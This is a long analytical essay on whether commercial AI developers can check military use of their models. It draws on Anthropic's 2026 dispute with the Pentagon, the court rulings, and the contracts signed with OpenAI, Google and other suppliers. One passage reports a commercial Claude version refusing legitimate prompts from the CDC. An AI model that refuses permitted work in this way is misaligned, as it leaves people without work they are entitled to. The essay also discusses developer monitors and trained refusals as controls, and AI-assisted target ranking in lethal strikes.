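# Military AI without commercial developers: who checks autonomous weapons when armed forces build or hold their own systems

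## How a commercial developer can act as a check on military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, find targets and plan strikes. Much of the software comes from commercial developers, meaning companies that train general AI models and sell access to them, not contractors that build weapons. Some developers restrict what a military customer may do with their models, and armed forces have responded by looking for systems that no supplier can restrict or withdraw. This raises the question of who outside the armed forces could stop a weapon that chooses its own targets from going into service.

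Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded that Anthropic remove both limits. Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an estimate by the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by September. Michael thought that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and wanted the department to use several in future.

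A company refused to support one class of weapon, and within seven months its customer had nearly finished replacing the company. Whether that was a loss of oversight or a healthy correction depends on what kind of check the company had been.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

The department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on, with nothing more for an operator to do. A person may still switch the weapon on and decide where to send it, but does not decide which particular target it fires at. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what the term means.

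A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans while a person formally decides. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform that the data company Palantir owns and licenses to the US military (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Its tools include language models, and Claude was one of them when the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by the Washington Post. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what the military could have managed before Maven.

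None of this made Claude an autonomous weapon. The military maintains that humans make the final calls, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. By that account, an officer receives a ranked list and approves a target, and a crew fires at it. The missile would still work without Claude, but the crew would not launch it without the officer's approval. The system would become an autonomous weapon if engineers connected the ranking to a launcher so that the top entry triggered a shot without approval. The model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output, could be identical in both set-ups. Autonomy in the directive's sense belongs to the whole chain from sensor to weapon, and a language model can only be one component of that chain.

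A ban on autonomous weapons would not restrict the use of AI to rank targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long any of them spent on a given target, but it does suggest that human approval may be largely a formality.

### What a developer can do

A developer's most visible tool is the usage limit, a rule in its policy or in a contract on what customers may do with its model. Anthropic's policy for defence work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited only a short list of uses, including the two in dispute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in July 2026 that its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems" (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial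 Intelligence*, 2026). The department prefers an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limit from the developer.

A usage limit is only a promise by the customer. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government, describes the company's policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The customer could break the rule without consequence if nobody told the developer.

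A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and these refusals work even when nobody is monitoring how the model is used. They can also block the wrong requests. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. The court found that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals that obstruct a health agency are an imprecise way to police an army, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can usually train them away.

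A developer can also act as a check through updates, because it decides how the next version will behave and who receives it. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model as a software company patches a program. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Two federal courts reached opposite views on this. The California court saw no way for Anthropic to reach a model after delivery. The federal appeals court in Washington, ruling two to one under a different statute, thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The disagreement shows a problem with relying on developers as a check, because a military customer will see any control strong enough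 to restrain it as a security risk.

Every other response a developer can make depends on seeing how the customer uses its model. On its commercial service, Anthropic runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The government version has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but cannot interrupt anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. An Anthropic executive raised a question with a software vendor about Claude's part in a military operation. Anthropic assured the department that it had no objection to that use, but the department still cited the executive's remark among its grounds for treating the company as a risk.

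Employees have some leverage. Thousands of Google staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, the programme that produced the Maven Smart System, and Google pulled out. eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* reports that in 2026 more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to take the same position as Anthropic. OpenAI still announced its own deal with the department. A company can also object in public, as Anthropic did. This halts nothing by itself, but it alerts legislators and the press to a disagreement that would otherwise stay hidden in a classified contract.

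Finally, a developer can withdraw its service, which is a stronger check the harder it is for the customer to find a substitute. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an official conceded the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. The department had replaced most of it by September. Toh and Mullins note that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract after Google left in 2018.

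### Five supply arrangements

How much a developer can still act as a check on military AI depends on where the model runs and who may change it. A military's technical independence is its ability to run, change and replace its AI without a given developer's cooperation. Five arrangements illustrate the different degrees of independence.

The military depends most on a developer when it sends queries to a model on the developer's own servers, much as other paying customers do. The developer can then monitor the traffic, within the privacy terms it has agreed to, and can close the account within hours.

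For secret work, the developer's model more often runs in a government cloud, on a closed network to which the developer has little or no access. Amodei (2026) claims in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks. A developer can try to negotiate for some of the control it loses on a closed network. OpenAI's agreement reportedly confines its models to the cloud and places security-cleared engineers inside the department, though the contract is not public and the parties negotiated it without congressional oversight, as the University of Oxford (2026) notes in an expert comment. A cloud-only term makes a model hard to use aboard a drone that has lost its radio link, because the model runs only in a data centre. The department is still working out such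 arrangements. In October 2026 Michael ordered a study of commercial AI on classified networks, including how vendors could reach customer data there, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

A developer may instead deliver the model's parameters. If the government stores and runs them and can change them without the developer's consent, the model is government-held, whoever trained it. The terms of delivery depend on intellectual property. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the department had a coherent published strategy in this area but made it conflicted by threatening Anthropic.

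A military does not need to negotiate with the developer of an open-weight model, because the developer has already published the parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. The armed forces can adapt the model in-house. A military with enough data, computers and engineers can also train its own model from scratch, with no outside developer.

| Means of constraint | On the developer's servers | In a government cloud | Delivered parameters | Open-weight model, adapted in-house | Trained in-house |
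|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | Yes, with monitoring | On paper | On paper, if the contract keeps them | Licence terms at most | None |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, in the version supplied | Until the government retrains the model | Until the military retrains the model | Only those the military wants |
| Control of updates | Full | New versions only | New versions only | Future releases only | None |
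| Sight of use | Yes, within privacy terms | Little or none | None | None | None |
| Staff refusal | Can affect current service | Can hold up new versions | Can hold up new versions | Before release only | The military's own staff |
| Public objection | Well informed | Poorly informed | Poorly informed | Poorly informed | No developer to object |
| Withdrawal of service | Immediate | Slow: no new versions or support | Slow: no new versions or support | None | None |

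Real cases will not always fit one column. Anthropic's case falls near the border between a government cloud and delivered parameters, because the company could not monitor its model or switch it off after handing it over, but the department still needed Anthropic for newer models.

A developer loses much of its ability to check military use when its model moves from its own servers to a classified network, because it can no longer see how the model is used or cut off service immediately. If a military already uses such a network, switching to its own model therefore removes less outside scrutiny than it would if the developer still hosted the model. The switch still ends the developer's say over the next version and removes outsiders who know the model well and can speak up about it.

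Armed forces that don't depend on a commercial model developer can still depend on other companies. Palantir would own the Maven platform even if the government owned every model on it.

### Whether a developer is a third-party check

A third-party check is scrutiny by a body that neither builds the system nor answers to those who use it. Strictly, a developer does not qualify because it builds the model, but it has some of the abilities that the word "check" covers. Four tests distinguish these abilities.

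To meet the access criterion, a body must be able to see the system and how people use it. A commercial developer has this access when the system runs on its own servers. It loses that access on classified networks, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in Anthropic's case.

Competence is the developer's greatest strength as a check on military AI, but only in some areas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the department conducts operations. That claim is about right, because knowing that a model misjudges unusual cases does not qualify anyone to say whether a particular strike is lawful or how a missile's seeker will perform in fog.

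The developer is not an independent check, because the military pays it and its managers answer to its owners. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic's owners have included buyers of its shares on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. A company can still act against its immediate commercial interest, as Anthropic did when it held to its limits at a cost that it puts in the billions of dollars. But nothing obliges its next management, or another company, to do the same.

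The remaining test is whether the developer can stop a project. A check is enforceable when it is backed by a consequence that the military cannot waive by itself, such as a withheld approval, withheld money or a court order. A developer has less power than this, because it can withhold its own product but cannot forbid the weapon, and the military can take the same project to a competitor.

### The argument for an oversight gap

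People often express a general unease about armed forces that hold or build their own AI, but the worry can be stated as the following argument.

1. Developers' limits have restrained what armed forces do with AI, or could have done so.
2. Those limits hold only while the military needs something from the developer that it cannot readily get elsewhere.
3. Armed forces are shedding that need, by adding suppliers and by holding or building models themselves.
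4. No other body now examines autonomous weapons with access, competence, independence and the power to stop them.
5. Autonomous weapons ought to face such an examination from outside the armed forces.
6. So as armed forces become technically independent, autonomous weapons lose a partial outside check, and nothing enforceable replaces it.

Premise 2, on dependence, has fair support from the replacement of Google and Anthropic. Premise 1 looks weaker, because a developer that cannot see its model in use may have restrained very little through contractual limits. If those limits restrained nothing, there was no check to lose. The complaint against the armed forces would still stand, since Premises 4 and 5 would describe a gap that existed before any developer refused anything. The argument therefore depends mostly on Premise 4, a factual claim about military reviewers, legislatures, courts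 and treaty bodies that could be true in one country and false in another.

Three positions dominate the debate:

- Amodei holds that a developer should refuse a narrow set of uses which its models cannot perform safely or which would undermine democratic values, even while the military makes the military decisions.
- Michael holds that no single private company should set the rules for the US military, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a vendor which reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.
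- Toh and Mullins hold that the government should rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee key parts of its AI, because a military that rents its technology has limited ability to control it.

The second camp is less united than it appears. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also thinks Anthropic should have raised its concerns through democratic channels, but it wants Congress and the courts to decide which uses are acceptable. That would allow limits well beyond current law and a check that the department could not remove by changing suppliers. Toh and Mullins accept premise 3 as a goal but draw a different conclusion from it. They think a government is better placed to supervise its systems if it owns them. Ownership would solve the problem of access, but it would not make the supervisor independent of the people who use the weapon.

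## Two developers that refused: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

Google and Anthropic have each refused military AI work that the US Department of Defense wanted from them. Google gave up a contract in 2018. Anthropic wanted to keep its contract in 2026 but would not drop two usage limits. The department continued with other suppliers both times, so the cases are good evidence of how much a developer's refusal can restrain the military.

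### Google and Project Maven

The department launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring commercial AI into military intelligence. Its early software searched drone video for people and vehicles so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. Toh and Mullins describe the project's wider aim as producing targets and other battlefield intelligence at scale, and identify Google as the main industry partner.

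The Google employees who protested in the spring of 2018 asked the company to cancel its part in the project and to promise never to build technology for war. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Within a week it published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons.

Palantir took over the contract, and Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision company Clarifai also took on Maven work. The programme's main product, the Maven Smart System, has since helped the US military carry out strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, using data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. Palantir owns the system even though taxpayers paid for its development. Toh and Mullins complain that the protest made people argue about automated warfare but hardly about whether the military should outsource this work at all.

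Google's exit changed who built the system and may have slowed the work a little, but nothing suggests that it changed what the system does.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. Google removed the passage on weapons from its principles in February 2025, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the old text. In December 2025 the department chose Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for staff.

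### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

The usage policy for Anthropic's work with the department had always contained the two prohibitions that ended that work. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that both prohibitions were in force when the department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

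The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which would also cover its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two of them. From December to early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language, and the court found their tone respectful throughout.

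Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model could remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to stay within the law would permit too much. This problem would grow as models improved. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values, so its objection was not purely technical.

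On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every departmental contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that none of his many other vendors had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the department.

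Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the limits. It is hard to believe both threats, because the department would have to consider Claude both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

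Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that depended on them six months to do so. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the US military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth's department completed the paperwork on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

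### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes that differ in whose sabotage they cover. Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Section 4713 of the title on public contracts, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March. It challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and everything else before Judge Rita Lin in California.

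Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March, a temporary order that applies until the judge decides the case. It suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. Lin described the government's conduct as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and the two sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

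The section 4713 designation stayed in force after three D.C. Circuit judges declined, on 8 April, Anthropic's request to suspend it while the case ran. They considered the potential harm to each side and did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the department obtains AI in wartime. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

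Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by imposing the penalties without first giving it a fair hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order defence contractors to boycott the company. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

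By then the government was relying on less evidence. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after both Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Its lawyers no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to deployed models, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining argument was that the department did not trust Anthropic. Lin did not rule on whether a developer should have a say in how armed forces use its models, and she wrote that the department could choose any vendor.

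On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating the product. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but they thought that a supplier's motive doesn't matter under the statute. They also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

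The two courts can both be right about the law, because the statutes are worded differently. Their accounts of the facts are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements had provoked the government, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the contract dispute had, although both were looking at much the same weeks of negotiation.

The refusals that a developer trains into its model are now a legal ground for excluding it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing, in good faith, lawful restrictions that officials dislike. The National Law Review article adds that a software company might also count as a supply chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying or send out updates.

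The decision allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and to forbid contractors from using it in department work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, accusing the majority of turning a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, denying that the case raises any legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed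 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not yet ruled on the request. In California, Lin's ruling has become a permanent injunction, and *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review) mentions no further step there.

Anthropic's lawsuits were about how the government may treat a supplier that says no. None of these judges decided whether the department may build an autonomous weapon, or whether Claude is fit to be part of one.

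### Whether the military has stopped using Claude

On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Michael estimated that about 90% of classified AI work had moved by September, which suggests that the components narrowly missed the deadline. Later that month the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in the Maven Smart System, and the BBC reported this on 5 October.

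Toh and Mullins wrote on 26 October that it was far from clear whether the military had stopped depending on Anthropic's technology, and they cited press reports of a struggle to remove Claude from critical systems. Those reports show that the removal was difficult, but they date from March, six months before the department's statement, so they cannot contradict it.

The only support for the department's claim is still its own statement. Anthropic cannot confirm it, because it cannot see who is running a deployed model. The situation at the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, is also unresolved. Lin noted press reports that the agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in the spring, after the designation. Most likely, Claude is gone from the main classified systems and nobody outside the department can say whether anything remains elsewhere.

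Toh and Mullins also question whether the department has found an adequate replacement. So far, no public measurements compare how well the removed model and its successor work.

### What the refusals restrained

Anthropic's ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons may not have restrained the department, because there is little evidence that the department was about to use it that way. Lauren Kahn, who studies military AI at Georgetown University, has said that Claude was not connected to weapons. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied in February that it wanted "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD.

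Parnell's denial could have been truthful even if the department wanted weapons that Anthropic's limit would exclude, because a soldier switching on an autonomous weapon counts as human involvement.

It also seems odd that the department fought so hard over a use it said it had no interest in. It may have wanted to keep the option for when models improve, or it may have objected to any supplier writing such a rule, whatever the rule prohibited. The emails and memos in the court record fit both explanations.

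The attack on a school in Minab, Iran, shows how little Anthropic's limits covered. Amnesty International describes it as an unlawful US strike that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. In June 2026 Bloomberg interviewed Amodei about Claude's reported role in US targeting. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

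The first half of that answer follows from Anthropic's inability to see how the department used Claude, which left it dependent on what its customer or the press chose to tell it. The court record contains only one inquiry, the Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor. It does not show whether the executive doubted that the use was lawful or moral, or simply that Claude could do the job.

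The second half of Amodei's answer does more to weaken the idea that developers can police armed forces. If Claude did play a part in the Minab strike, perfect enforcement of both limits would not have prevented it. Anthropic never claimed to police target selection, and people who saw the company as a general safeguard against military AI expected much more than its contract offered.

Anthropic also never used its strongest leverage, which was to withdraw as Google had from Maven. Instead, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic probably could not have pulled out abruptly. Hegseth ordered it to keep supplying the department for up to six months after the ban, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time.

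Anthropic's refusal made a good deal of information public. Lin's 59-page August order describes how the department tests commercial models, what Claude Gov's safeguards record and who can read the results. Most of this would otherwise have stayed in contracts and classified systems. The dispute also drew in people with no stake in Anthropic's revenue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from 149 former judges and another from former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

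Few companies could bear the financial risk of refusing as Anthropic did. The D.C. Circuit majority doubted that the designation had done Anthropic much harm, because investors had reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller firm that sold mainly to the military might not survive the same treatment. Trade associations told Lin that their members, many of them government contractors, feared they could be next. The public learned something from Google's and Anthropic's refusals, but nobody has identified a weapon or an operation that either refusal stopped.

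### Michael's case against private limits

Michael has made the fullest argument that developers should not set such limits. He made it in his memo of 2 March and in a speech that month, which iTnews reported under the headline *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions*. His argument has an operational part and a democratic part, which need separate answers.

The operational concern is that a model with a supplier's restrictions might stop working in the middle of a mission. Michael wrote in the memo that AI models are easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. He added that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be relying on a black box controlled by a hostile party. He also says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to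 call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, but an officer facing incoming missiles has no time to call.

Much of this failed in the California court. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a deployed model, and that such a model is static and so cannot drift. Michael himself described the telephone call as a way to relax a limit, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. But Michael has a point about the burden, since a commander who urgently needed a prohibited use would have had to wait for permission or go without.

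A more careful version of the worry still holds. Anthropic trains a model before delivering it, and that training could lead the model to refuse at a bad moment without anyone at the company acting. The D.C. Circuit relied on this version. Government lawyers also told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They were right that testing can only sample what a model will do.

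The government conceded that this is equally true of models from every other supplier. It is therefore a reason to test models more thoroughly, keep several suppliers or hold models in government hands, rather than to single out Anthropic. It also supports Amodei's argument, because if the department cannot tell in advance how a model will behave in an operation, it has a strong reason not to let that model choose whom to kill.

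The democratic part of Michael's argument is stronger. He holds that elected bodies, not private companies, should set the rules for the armed forces. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not Amodei. Hegseth made the same point more crudely when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. If one developer may forbid autonomous weapons, another may impose a limit that Anthropic's supporters dislike, such as a ban on support for a particular ally or war. The rules of the US military would then depend on which company had won the latest contract.

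Amodei replies that he agrees about who makes military decisions. A company that declines some work decides only what it will sell, and the department can still buy elsewhere. The department did so within months, which suggests that Anthropic never held the veto that Hegseth attributed to it. This is a good defence of Anthropic, but it is a problem for anyone who wants developers to restrain armed forces. The easier a developer is to replace, the less it can dictate to an elected government or prevent what that government's military does.

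A better way to answer Michael is to accept his principle and ask which elected body set the rules he was defending. Hegseth imposed the all-lawful-uses wording by memorandum. Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it. Unless Congress has legislated, an all-lawful-uses clause therefore leaves much of the decision about autonomous weapons to the officials who want to use them. Michael can use his principle to object to a company's limits, but not to limits set by Congress.

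## The contracts that replaced Anthropic's limits

While Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, the Department of Defense signed up other suppliers on the terms it wanted. Some of those suppliers announced limits that sound much like Anthropic's, but the published contract wording is weaker than the announcements. Few people outside the department could tell whether it was following even that wording on a classified network.

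### Who signed, and on what terms

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed in February 2026 to put its Grok models on classified systems. OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. On 1 May the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a larger group. Reports disagree on whether it had seven members or eight because the announcement changed. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026) listed seven companies when the department e-mailed it out, and The Washington Times (2026) repeated that number. The version on the U.S. Department of War website adds Oracle, and Oracle (2026) announced its own agreement the same day. The right number is eight: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

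The department's announcement says all eight agreements are for "lawful operational use". Michael told a Washington conference that the companies had promised their tools "for all lawful use cases", according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*.

Hegseth's January memo gave officials 180 days to add the all-lawful-uses clause to AI contracts and told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), in the Lawfare article *Military AI Policy by Contract*, interprets this as covering a model's built-in refusals and filters as well as the contract. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump directed the military and national-security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. It is unconfirmed whether his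 directive also limits what suppliers may restrict, as Hegseth's memo does.

OpenAI is the only one of the eight companies known to have published part of its contract. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the department had given Congress no details of the deals beyond the "lawful operational use" wording. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether the companies had all received the same terms.

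### What OpenAI's agreement allows

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines. The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" scheme. The company also published the contract language that it believes secures these limits.

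That language first lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, find that these qualifications set no real limit. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful", operational requirements are whatever the department needs, and the department could probably write the safety protocols itself.

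The contract bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control. Warren notes that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than control. A government lawyer could argue that the directive never requires human control in the contract's sense. If that is right, the clause forbids nothing. OpenAI's public promise, which it repeated in July, has no such condition.

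Another sentence cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and includes the requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems pass rigorous testing before deployment, a duty the department already had. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human decision-maker's approval.

The surveillance terms changed after the deal drew protests from users and AI company employees. The original text listed existing laws and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI published an addition barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that government agencies may lawfully buy such data. The ban on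 this tracking therefore seems to be the only published limit on use that forbids something the law allows. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task.

OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service. The two sentences OpenAI published from the revised contract do not mention this, and The Intercept (2026) noted in March that it was unclear whether the assurance was binding. The published revision did not change the wording on autonomous weapons.

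OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This restriction goes beyond what the law requires, but it rules out less than OpenAI claims, because a model in a data centre could still pick targets for any drone that kept its radio link.

### If the law or the department's policy changes

OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the laws and policies of early 2026 even if they later change. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national-security partnerships, said the company "intended" applicable law to mean the law on the date of signing.

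Howard and Versweyveld think a court would read it as the law on the date of use. They rely on a line of Supreme Court cases, including one from 1911 in which the Court sided with a railway that had stopped honouring lifetime free passes after Congress banned them. They also cite a 1996 case about savings banks whose agreements with regulators required them to obey "all applicable" rules. On their account, the Court took this to include future rules, and held that the government might owe damages for changing the law but could not sign away its power to change it.

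These precedents are less similar to OpenAI's case than the two writers suggest. Congress had forbidden what the railway promised. The worry about OpenAI's contract is that the department will loosen its own policy, and no law would stop it from keeping a stricter promise to a supplier. The better argument is that the published text contains no such promise. The standard way to make one is a freezing clause, which states that only the law in force at signing counts, and OpenAI has not shown that its contract includes one.

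If the department deleted the human-judgement requirement from Directive 3000.09, OpenAI would find little support in the contract's text when it argued that the 2023 version still bound the department. The weapons clause refers simply to "Department policy", and the 2023 date appears only in the sentence about testing.

### Google's agreement and the records from The Intercept's lawsuit

Google's classified agreement reportedly has a broader weapons clause than OpenAI's but expressly denies Google the power to enforce it. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters account of the terms, which Reuters could not verify. The two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight and control. That wording could cover the targeting software that OpenAI's clause leaves out. But the reported passage does not define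 "appropriate", and the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

More than 600 Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Tom's Hardware reports that Google did leave a narrower project in February, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review.

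The fullest documentary evidence comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit by The Intercept, an investigative news site. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages on the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and on later amendments. According to The Intercept, all four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", exchange information with the Pentagon, and forecast the risks of coming models. The Pentagon was therefore paying the companies to warn it about risks while rejecting their right to set limits.

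The government blacked out much of this material. Only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's, covers use on classified networks, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the others.

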